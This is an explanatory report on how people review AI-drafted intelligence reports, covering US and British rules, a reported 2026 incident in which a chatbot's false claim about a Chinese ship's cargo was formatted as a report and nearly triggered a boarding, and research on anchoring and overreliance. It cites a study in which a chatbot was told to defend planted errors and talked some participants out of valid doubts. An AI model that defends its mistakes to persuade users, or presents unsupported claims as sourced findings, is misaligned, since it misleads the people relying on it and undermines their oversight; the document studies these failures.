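# Human review of AI-drafted intelligence reports

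## How intelligence products are written and reviewed, and what machines now draft

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects, and write assessments of it for presidents, ministers, diplomats and commanders. For most of their history, people did all the writing. In the last few years, agencies in the United States and Britain have begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize incoming material and draft text. Officials usually add that a human will check the result. In this review, an analyst, and then an editor or manager, reads what the model wrote and decides whether it can be sent to readers.

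The value of human review depends heavily on what the reviewer has read. A reviewer who knows the underlying material can notice that a draft omits something important, while one who has read only the draft can notice little beyond weak arguments and contradictions. This section therefore starts with how a report is made and who reads what along the way.

### From raw reports to a leader's desk

A raw report is a single item of collected intelligence that no one has analyzed yet, such as an intercepted phone call or an agent's account. A finished product is an assessment for decision-makers that analysts write from many raw reports. In an invented example, four raw reports come in over three days about Sarel, a port in a country on bad terms with its neighbor.

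1. An intercept, in which a harbor official tells a shipping company that the navy is closing Berth 4 to merchant ships for ten days.
2. A satellite photograph of two naval supply ships at Berth 4.
3. An agent's account. A dock foreman has told the agent that the navy wants the berth for its yearly exercise.
4. A second intercept, a day later, in which a navy fuel clerk grumbles that the exercise is off and the ships are loading anyway.

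People have already written and edited even the raw reports. The officer who runs an agent writes up their conversation, and a colleague at headquarters removes details that might identify the agent and adds a line on how well placed the agent is. A linguist translates intercepted calls and selects the parts worth reporting. After this stage hardly anyone hears the calls or meets the agent, so "seeing the raw reports" means seeing these texts.

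The next step is triage, in which analysts sort incoming raw reports to decide which are worth reading and which belong in a product. The analyst who covers Sarel's navy receives far more than four items, most of them useless, in a queue that software has already filtered by subject and keyword. The analyst skims titles, opens some reports and skips the rest. The analyst could easily skip a fuel clerk's complaint, and no later step would reliably bring it back.

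The analyst then writes the draft with the chosen reports open and adds notes that tie statements to sources. In the United States, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, sets the rules for those notes. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Before handing the draft on, the analyst checks it against the reports. This is the best-informed check in the process, because the analyst has read the sources and remembers at least some of what they set aside, but the analyst is also the person who made any mistakes in the draft.

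The draft then goes to reviewers without most of the raw reports. Practice varies between offices and much of it is secret, but usually a manager reads the draft first, followed by one or more editors. Reviewers often have the clearance to open the cited reports, but they mostly work from the draft itself and question the analyst where a claim seems poorly supported or a conclusion seems to go beyond its evidence.

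In coordination, the analyst sends the draft to other offices and agencies that follow the same subject, and they may propose changes or register a disagreement. These readers have their own queues of incoming reports, so a naval intelligence analyst who opened the fuel clerk's complaint on the day it arrived could see at once that the Sarel draft lacks it. After the first analyst's own work, coordination is therefore the most likely stage for someone to spot a gap, but it depends on luck. The other office must have read the right report and remember it. It must also have been allowed to see the report, because agencies restrict their most sensitive reports to short lists of people.

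Last, a briefer takes the finished product to the leader. The US president's daily briefing has a fixed morning deadline. The briefer reads the product and some background to prepare for questions. The leader reads a page or listens to a summary, and only occasionally asks for the raw report the product is based on.

*AI and Expertise* (Martin, 2026), an essay that a counterintelligence analyst published under a pen name through the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as leaders' delegation of their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can do what they lack the time or access to do. People within the service delegate in the same way. Editors rely on the analyst for everything they haven't read, and the briefer relies on the editors. Until recently, one person near the start of this process had read the material. When a model writes the draft, it may be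 that nobody has, and the analyst may rely on the model's reading.

### What machines now draft

A machine draft is the text of an intelligence product, written entirely or mostly by a language model. A reviewer is anyone who must check a draft before it goes out. The analyst is the first reviewer of a machine draft, and an editor or manager reviews it later.

OSIRIS, the most widely used tool in the public record, supports work that comes shortly before drafting. The CIA developed this generative AI system for open-source material, which anyone could read or buy. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. OSIRIS produces summaries with source notes, and analysts can ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. The summaries are not finished products, and an analyst who doubts one can usually check the original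 article. But an analyst who reads a summary of forty articles instead of the articles themselves leaves some of the triage to the model.

Intelligence services also use such tools on material other than newspapers. In September 2024, William Burns and Richard Moore, then the heads of the CIA and MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service), wrote in the *Financial Times* that both services were using generative AI for tasks that included summarizing.

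The clearest statement about drafting came from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, in a speech on April 9, 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the agency would build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. He said a coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Key judgments are a product's main conclusions, the part busy readers are most likely to read, and tradecraft means the profession's working methods. The tools would also help with triage and flag trends for analysts to look into.

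All of that was still a plan, for which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gave a two-year timetable. Ellis also described a larger change within ten years, in which officers would manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* carried a fuller version of the Defense One story, in which humans "would still be looped into the process". That phrase doesn't specify how much review humans would do, which could range from rereading every source to clicking a button.

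The planned tasks cover much of the production chain. The same set of tools would help choose the raw reports, write the conclusions, edit the prose and judge whether the draft meets the standards. If the triage tool ranks the fuel clerk's complaint too low for the drafting tool to use, an analyst who starts from the draft has no particular reason to look for it.

Ellis said that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Accounts of that report differ. Defense One and Government Executive wrote only that the agency used AI to generate it, while Semafor, in a short item eight days after the speech, wrote that no human was involved. The first two stories make the weaker claim and came from a reporter who covered the speech, so they are the ones to rely on. It's also unclear what kind of report this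 was, because "intelligence report" can mean a finished product or a write-up of one piece of collection. Putting an intercept into standard format is a much smaller job for a machine than assessing a navy's intentions.

The better-documented case of products going out with little or no human handling is at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images and makes maps for the US government. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the agency, said publicly in 2025 that it was issuing AI-generated products that "no human hands" had touched, in a template that marks them as such. The error rate of these products is not public. The practice also doesn't carry over simply to written assessments. An image product can be as plain as a count of ships at a berth, which someone can check against the photograph in a minute, but a written judgment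 such as "the exercise is routine" can't be checked that way.

Agencies face pressure to have machines draft more of their reports. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because there isn't one: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive."

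### A machine draft with two faults

Suppose a model receives the four raw reports from Sarel and writes this:

> Sarel's navy has closed Berth 4 to merchant ships for ten days and moved three supply ships there for its yearly exercise. The activity is likely routine.

"Three supply ships" is a false statement, meaning a claim in the draft that its sources do not support, because the photograph shows two. The missing second intercept is an omission, meaning important source reporting that the draft leaves out. A leader who knew that the navy had called off its exercise but was loading ships anyway would probably not think the activity routine.

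A reviewer who opens the photograph will find the wrong number, but checking the draft phrase by phrase will not reveal the omission. The reviewer could open the report behind each phrase, correct "three" to "two", and finish with a draft in which every factual phrase has a source but the conclusion is still badly misleading. Even "for its yearly exercise" would pass, because the dock foreman did say so. Only someone who reads the fourth report, or already knows of it, can see what is missing.

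A reviewer ratifies a draft by approving it without changing its substance, whether or not it deserved approval. A reviewer who changes "moved" to "sent" and passes the Sarel paragraph has ratified it. Many drafts are fine, and ratifying those is the right decision. But from outside, a careful reviewer with a good draft looks the same as a careless reviewer with a bad one. Telling them apart takes a catch rate, the share of a draft's faults that a reviewer finds, with omissions and false statements counted separately. The reviewer who corrected the number of ships and stopped there found every false statement and no omissions, a difference that a combined score of one fault in two wouldn't show.

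A human analyst could have written the same paragraph. The main difference with a machine draft is where the reviewer starts. A human author would have had the queue in front of them and chosen, rightly or wrongly, to leave the fuel clerk out. The reviewer of a machine draft starts from a fluent paragraph and may never learn that there was a choice. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that assessments from AI sound authoritative, so "analysts may overweight them". The article describes a possible effect, and measuring how often it occurs takes experiments.

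### What US rules ask of the reviewer

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is the basic US rule on analysis. It predates today's language models, and though ODNI has amended it since, it has no passage on AI. Several of its requirements still apply to a machine draft. Analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information", and analysis "should be informed by all relevant information available". Analysts should also stay alert to the influence of existing judgments, which is relevant when they are handed a ready-made conclusion. The Sarel paragraph fails these standards because the second intercept was available and relevant, and it contradicted the conclusion.

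Other parts of ICD 203 govern wording. "Likely" must mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and a product may not put a confidence level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood. Software can check rules like these from the text alone, and Ellis's planned coworkers would probably do it well. But a tool that has only the draft and the standards would find nothing missing in the Sarel paragraph. To check for contrary information, it would also need the raw reports, including the ones discarded in triage.

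The directive is much vaguer about who does the checking. It sets requirements for analysts and for products in general, and it makes the heads of agencies responsible for ensuring that their products apply the standards. Agencies must also regularly evaluate their products and report on these evaluations to ODNI each year, and ODNI periodically conducts its own reviews. None of this requires a specific person to compare a given draft with the raw reporting before release. Analysts also apply the standards in a manner that suits, among other things, a product's "production timeline", so someone could argue that a hurried product needs less checking.

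ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closer. Avril Haines signed it on January 17, 2025, in her last days as Director of National Intelligence. A later amendment removed references to diversity programs but did not change the duties of staff, two of which bear directly on review. Staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI, and they "shall be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" its recommendations or findings "when appropriate".

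The second of these guarantees a power but doesn't require anyone to use it or specify what a reviewer must read first. An agency could satisfy it by giving analysts a reject button, which would help with Sarel only if the analyst already had some reason to press it. The line on accountability usefully settles who answers for a bad product, but an analyst who will take the blame still needs the time and the sources to find the fault.

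ICD 505 has further provisions that a reviewer might lean on, and they are uneven:

- Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. There are exceptions for operations, security and the protection of sources and methods. ODNI did not define "substantially", so it is hard to know whether a machine draft keeps its label once an analyst has rewritten half of it.
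- Agencies must keep data traceable between what goes into an AI system and what comes out, "to the maximum extent practicable". This could be the most useful line in the directive. A reviewer with a full list of what the model received could see that it received four reports and cited three. A reviewer with only the links from each sentence back to its source could not.
- Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and have a process for dealing with outputs that are unexpected, inaccurate or unintentionally biased. The audits test the system and its compliance with guidance. They don't test whether the people who review its drafts catch anything, and a draft that is accurate line by line but incomplete may not strike anyone as "inaccurate".
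- Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the public's terms. An analyst who pastes news articles into a free chatbot is therefore largely outside it, though other policies still apply.

Another question is how to cite a machine. On December 2, 2024, ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which adds detail to ICD 206 on publicly available information, commercial data and open-source intelligence. ODNI attributed the standard to the "rapid and continued growth" of such data and the growing usefulness of AI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network that the standard also covers all-source analysis, which combines open material with secret reporting.

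Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a practitioner's guide, explains the AI provisions by analogy with human sources. Just as an analyst citing a human source describes that person's access and reliability, an analyst who uses a model should tell the reader its version, settings, prompt, training data and accuracy. These details matter because the same model with a different prompt can give a materially different summary of the same reports. When a source changes quickly and shaped the conclusions, the analyst must also keep a record of it for at least a year.

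This helps a later reader decide how far to trust a model's output, but it is less help to the person who has to check a draft today. A perfect citation for the Sarel paragraph would name the model, the version and the prompt, but the fuel clerk would still be missing. The standard also deals with open and commercial information, so a draft that a model wrote entirely from intercepts and agents' accounts seems to fall outside it, although the notice requirement in ICD 505 would still apply. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open-source work, said that "You just can't outsource this out to a machine" and that people have to do their part as well. The standard provides a citation format for that part, but analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate and validate AI output, according to Ellis in The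 Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*.

### Newer rules, and Britain

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists "robust, steerable, controllable" systems and clear lines of accountability among its aims. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability with agency leaders and commanders. These officials are several levels above anyone who checks a draft.

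NSPM-11 also weakens the basis for part of ICD 505. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and orders new policy on governing AI in national security systems. ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices from the Biden memorandum and its companion framework, so that section now relies on a memorandum that is no longer in force. The duties to answer for AI-assisted work and to be able to reject it don't cite the Biden memorandum and probably survive as written.

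It is uncertain how long ICD 203, 206 and 505 will remain in force. In April 2026, before the new memorandum, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed all three, under a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". In July the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the directives that have become public, included no AI directive later than ICD 505.

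The most relevant public text in Britain is an advisory study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, which the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published in April 2024. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned it with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The study recommended that the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment write guidance on expressing uncertainty in assessments that draw on AI. It also proposed training for analysts and decision-makers, and formal accreditation of AI systems. It dealt mainly with how to tell a minister what part AI had played in an assessment, and less with how an analyst should check a machine draft before the minister sees it.

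## False machine-assisted reports that people passed on

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US commanders nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had prepared with AI. The public account is detailed enough to trace the report from person to person, but nearly all of it comes from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN.

### The Chinese ship report

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story on September 18. An analyst in US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to the CNN text quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret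 signals intelligence in government holdings". Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. The chatbot wrongly answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The report circulated across the military, and forces began preparing to intercept the ship.

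CNN's four sources gave different accounts of how far the US military got. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long passage from CNN that distinguishes what each source said. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two, and one other source, said military planes were in the air. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes all of these details to all four sources, which makes the last stages look better supported than they are.

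Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

### Where someone could have stepped in

People had at least six chances to check the report, but the public record shows a successful check only at the last one.

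1. The chatbot answers. The analyst already had intelligence about the manifest, so the obvious check was to put the answer next to the manifest and the intercepts. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the analyst did not detect the error. That could mean that the analyst never looked at the sources, or that the analyst looked and couldn't tell. Many parts that a weapons program needs, such as vacuum pumps, also have ordinary industrial uses, and a cargo list may not settle what they are for.
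2. AI puts the answer into report format. The analyst had a second chance to read the text here, and nothing public shows that the analyst changed or questioned anything of substance.
3. The report goes out. In many offices a supervisor or release officer would read a report at this stage. None of the public accounts mentions one. News stories leave out a lot, so there may have been a second reader, but if there was, that person ratified the report.
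4. Other parts of the military receive it. Analysts elsewhere could have searched their own holdings for anything that supported such a startling claim. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive, and there is no sign that a recipient objected at this point.
5. Planners prepare the boarding. They had an obvious reason to ask how anyone knew what was on the ship. If they asked early on, the answer didn't stop the preparations.
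6. Officials take a closer look, shortly before the operation. This check worked.

The least is known about the last check. Nobody has said publicly who the officials were, what made them look, or which documents they opened. In the CNN passage, officials made the discovery, and a special operations analyst had put the report together. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* seems to misread this, crediting the discovery to the analyst, which would put the catch much closer to the drafting.

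CNN's wording leaves open whether the officials first learned that a chatbot was involved or first checked the underlying intelligence. If they grew suspicious because they learned of the chatbot, a plain notice at the top of the report might have prompted the same check days or hours earlier. If they went to the intelligence first, found nothing about nuclear components, and only then asked where the claim came from, a notice would have mattered less and access to the sources would have mattered more.

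Either way, the recipients don't seem to have known about the AI from the start, since officials "found" it. The notice requirement in ICD 505 may not have covered this report, because Special Operations Command is a military command, not one of the 18 intelligence agencies. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's finding that organizations across the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable and its personnel to exercise appropriate judgment, but an analyst who trusted a chatbot's answer could sincerely believe he had done so.

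### What remains unconfirmed

The many articles about the ship retell CNN's story, so ten of them are no stronger evidence than one. CNN's four sources largely agreed, which is decent support for the outline of events, but they were anonymous and no document has become public.

Officials did not confirm or deny the account when CNN asked. Schuler and Ynet report that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based part of the command, did not respond, while Raw Story says they declined to comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either.

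The accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, while Ynet places the analyst at Special Operations Command and links only the information to Hawaii. If the report did come from Hawaii, its author and the forces preparing to act on it probably belonged to different commands on opposite sides of the world, so recipients who had doubts couldn't have asked the author about them in person.

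It is also not public which chatbot the analyst used. Ynet reports that it was unclear whether it was a commercial product or a government system. A tool connected to classified databases seems more likely, because the answer drew on classified intercepts, which an ordinary public chatbot can't access. However, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models "at all classification levels".

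The model hasn't been publicly named, so outsiders can't tell whether a better one would have avoided the mistake. The Maritime Executive suggests that older and cheaper chatbots are more likely to make things up, which is true in general but is weak evidence about this one. It also isn't known whether the tool showed the analyst which intercepts it had used. If it did, the analyst had only a short list of items to check. Otherwise, a proper check would have meant searching the databases again by hand, which an analyst who had turned to a chatbot to save time might well not do.

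CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, which limits what anyone can conclude about the error. If the manifest listed tractor parts and the chatbot turned them into centrifuge parts, a quick look at the manifest would have exposed the mistake. But if the chatbot combined a vague cargo description with an intercept about a different shipment, each piece would have had a real source, and the mistake would have been in combining them. A reviewer who only confirmed that the cited items existed would then have passed the report. CNN states only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, which could mean either invention or bad inference, so the error may not have been a hallucination in the sense of something the model made up, although people often use that word for any such error.

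The main response from Congress came within days. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The three are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defense spending panels. They asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine the incident. They also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographic data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. The senators gave no detail about what anyone reviewing the platform's output did, so the strike adds little on how people check drafts.

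The letter shows that senior members of the relevant committees took the ship story seriously, but it does not confirm the story. The senators cited "a public report" and wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", and IANS noted that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. An inspector general with access to the records could find most of the missing facts. The chatbot's logs should contain the analyst's questions and the chatbot's answers, and message records should show who approved the report and who received it.

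### A familiar format as a false sign of checking

Several accounts partly blame the report's appearance for the failure. The Maritime Executive describes it as "formatted like any other". Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This is the journalists' inference, since no one has quoted a commander saying the format persuaded them. Commanders may have reacted mainly to the words "nuclear weapons", or to the name of the command that sent the report. The inference is still plausible, and it would apply to any machine draft.

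A standard format has been a fair sign, though never proof, that someone checked a report. Someone had to know the template and fill it in, and the report usually went through an office with its own procedures before it reached readers. Filling in a template by hand is also a weak check in itself, because an analyst who can't say where a claim comes from will notice the empty space. A model can fill that space with something that reads well, and the analyst may never have to think about where the claim came from.

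Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports a week in a standard format, and a second person has checked 95 of them against their sources. Readers there have good reason to trust the format. Then analysts elsewhere start turning chatbot answers into reports in the same format, adding 50 a week without a check by a second person. Now only 95 of the 150 weekly reports, or about 63 percent, have been checked. Because the reports look the same as before, readers have no reason to trust them less until something goes wrong.

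Reformatting the chatbot's answer removed the signs that it came from a chatbot without adding any evidence. This problem is separate from how often models make mistakes. If the analyst had pasted the raw answer into an email, with the question above it, recipients would have read the same false claim, but they would have known its source, and some would probably have asked what else supported it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's template for products that "no human hands" have touched, by contrast, makes the lack of human handling visible.

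If most reports eventually carry a notice that AI helped to write them, though, readers will learn to skip it. A more useful notice would name the person who compared the claims with the sources and list the sources that person opened. This information would have to come from that person, or from a log of the files they opened, because a model can write a convincing notice too.

### People did catch the error

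On a more favorable reading, human review worked. People read the report, doubted it and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, which continued its voyage. The Maritime Executive concludes that the error was "merely a misuse of resources" because it was caught in time. On this view, a military process has several layers because the early ones fail, and scrutiny rightly increases as an action becomes more dangerous.

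An earlier case gives this reading some support, because people misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo without a machine's help. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, until inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. In 2026, officials discovered the mistake by examining a report, before anyone had to search a ship.

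Even so, the catch is weak evidence for the value of reviewing drafts. It happened outside the drafting chain, after the report had circulated, and the person best placed to check the claim had already passed it on. The late scrutiny probably also owed a lot to the stakes, because officials are likely to ask for the evidence again before sending armed troops onto a Chinese vessel. Most intelligence reports don't lead to an operation. They go into a briefing or a database, or become a source for the next assessment, and a false claim about cargo could remain there for years without anyone having a strong reason to recheck it.

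One success also isn't enough to calculate a catch rate, because nobody has published how many false reports went through the same process. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but it doesn't give their number or describe how they came to light. Reporters hear only about errors that someone caught, so even a long list would leave out the ones everyone missed.

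The false claim about the ship appeared in the text, which helped the officials who finally examined it. Anyone who doubted that the ship carried nuclear components could point to the phrase and ask what it was based on. If the chatbot had instead left out an intercept about real nuclear components, no planes would have taken off, and no official would have had a reason to investigate.

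## Reading the sources before the draft

Most reviewers who get a machine draft together with its source reports would probably open the draft first, because it is short and it is what they have to approve. The draft could then shape what they notice in the reports. Someone who has just read that Sarel's navy is preparing for its yearly exercise could take the fuel clerk's complaint for a grumble about a delay. They would be more likely to notice that the exercise has been cancelled if they read the four reports first.

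Anchoring is psychologists' term for the pull of a first figure or text on later judgment, even when people try to correct for it. The evidence is very good when the anchor is a number but more limited when it is a text. There is little evidence on whether a different reading order helps.

### Anchoring on numbers

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, even though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the UN. Paying people for accuracy didn't shrink the effect.

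Professionals can also be swayed by a number they are shown, even in their own field. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, look round a house and gave them a ten-page packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The $30,000 difference in asking price raised the average valuation by $14,550. Only about one agent in ten named the asking price as one of their main considerations. It influenced the agents' valuations even though they had walked through the house, which is about as close to the source as anyone can get.

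Anchoring has two main explanations. One is insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor and stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible, which leaves them too close to where they began. The other is selective recall. When people ask themselves whether the anchor could be right, they think of evidence that fits it, and then base their own estimate on that evidence. Psychologists have found support for both, and both may operate at once.

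The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If reviewers adjust too little, telling them to try harder might help. But if the draft has already biased which evidence they recall, extra effort won't help much, and they need to read the other evidence before they see the draft.

### When the anchor is a text

An agent can adjust from an asking price because it is a single number, but the Sarel paragraph offers no scale along which to adjust. It gives the reviewer a topic (a closed berth), an order (closure, then ships, then verdict) and an emphasis (the exercise explains everything). A reviewer who reads the paragraph before the reports will look for material on the berth, the ships and the exercise, and may never ask what the ships are loading. Selective recall seems to explain this case better than adjustment does, though the classic experiments didn't test it.

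The closest large experiment is about search engines. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed only the benefits or only the harms. The summary was generated from the headlines and snippets on the same page, so it gave readers no information that the control group, which saw no summary, lacked.

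The summaries still had a small to moderate effect on opinion. On a six-point scale of attitudes toward the product or practice, a summary of benefits raised the average by 0.38 points compared with no summary, and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.40. People who knew little about the topic were more open to the summaries of benefits. This is a reason to worry more about editors who cover many subjects than about analysts who specialize in one.

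This is similar to the problem of omissions. The summary left out half of the argument, and readers still leaned toward the half it included, even though the other half was further down the page.

The summary's placement mattered less. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.15 of a point for benefits and 0.26 for harms. The two shifts were statistically significant together, but the one for benefits was not significant alone. Placement had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. By subtraction, a summary in the middle of the page still moved attitudes by roughly 0.3 of a point, so seeing a few sources first seems to weaken a summary's influence only a little. But this was a weak test of reading the sources first, since people glanced at headlines for a minute or two and nobody asked them to form a view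 before they reached the summary.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 participants from two universities as they used a chatbot to complete a ranking quiz, summarize a 700-word article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the article task and 20 in the trip task. They grouped similar stretches of activity and checked which groups came from participants who kept many of the errors.

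Some participants scrolled slowly through the task page near the start, pausing at times and not using the chatbot. The researchers interpreted this as careful reading. The pattern appeared in groups with low or average reliance on the chatbot and never in a group with high reliance. Participants who relied little on the chatbot also described having "a rough outline in my mind" before they asked it for help.

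That fits the case for reading first, but careful people may both read the task and catch the errors without one causing the other. The analysis also began with 154 groups of behavior and ended with 18 that stood out, so some of the patterns could be due to chance.

Another pattern in the same logs is more worrying for reviewers who plan to read the draft first and trust their doubts. Nine people in the quiz paused, apparently suspecting an error, and then put their objections to the chatbot. One of them reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so this was a harsh test. Still, a reviewer who doubts a draft should check the reports rather than ask the model that wrote the draft.

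### First judgments, warnings and highlights

Reading the sources first is one of several ways to reduce a draft's influence on the reviewer. Another is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind in 2021 and, according to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), found that the measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the measures that worked best.

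People who form their own judgment first can still be swayed by a model's advice. In Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 people answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw a model's advice and answered again. On the bean estimates, they moved toward the advice in about 80 percent of trials and adopted it almost entirely in about a third. On the logic questions, where the advice was right half the time by design, accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent. It would have reached 62 percent if people had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the model had it.

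The trial compared plain advice with three alternatives. One added a standing disclaimer, one highlighted the words the model was least sure of, and one gave the reasoning but withheld the answer. All three could reduce over-reliance, but they mostly failed to make reliance better placed. The difference is easiest to see in the measure that Bo and colleagues used:

*appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice that people follow ÷ share of bad advice that people follow*

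They counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. A ratio of 1 means that people follow bad advice as readily as good. Suppose reviewers accept 80 percent of good drafts and 40 percent of bad ones, a ratio of 2. After a warning, they accept 60 percent of good drafts and 30 percent of bad ones. Fewer bad drafts get through, which may be worthwhile, but the ratio is still 2, so the reviewers are no better at telling good drafts from bad.

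Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer made people stick to their own view more often when the advice was bad, but they took much longer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people like the advice less.

The disclaimer's partial success looks like an exception. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial they cite, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how the students responded to its diagnostic advice. Warnings that described where a particular system tends to fail worked better. The notice that ICD 505 requires on AI-produced data is a general warning. A specific one might be that the drafting tool often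 omits short reports that contradict longer ones, but an agency would have to test its tool before it could write that.

The study that most resembles checking a draft against a source gives less support for reading first. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 34 employees of a large company to answer staff questions about leave, benefits and travel, using a policy document of about 550 words and an answer drafted by a model. Half the drafts were false. In some tasks, depending on their group, people had to read the document before seeing the rest, write their own answer before seeing the draft, or work with the relevant passages highlighted.

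None of the three significantly reduced the harm from false drafts. Average quality, scored on six yes-or-no questions, fell from 5.8 with good drafts to 4.3 with false ones. People used some of the model's text in 92 percent of tasks with a good draft and 13 percent with a false one, so they mostly noticed the false drafts. Part of the drop in quality probably came from having no usable draft.

This study is limited evidence. It had about eleven people in each group, so it could have missed a useful effect. The document was short and stayed open beside the draft the whole time, so the order of reading had less chance to matter than it would with forty reports. The study also used an old model, and the faults in the draft were false statements, not omissions.

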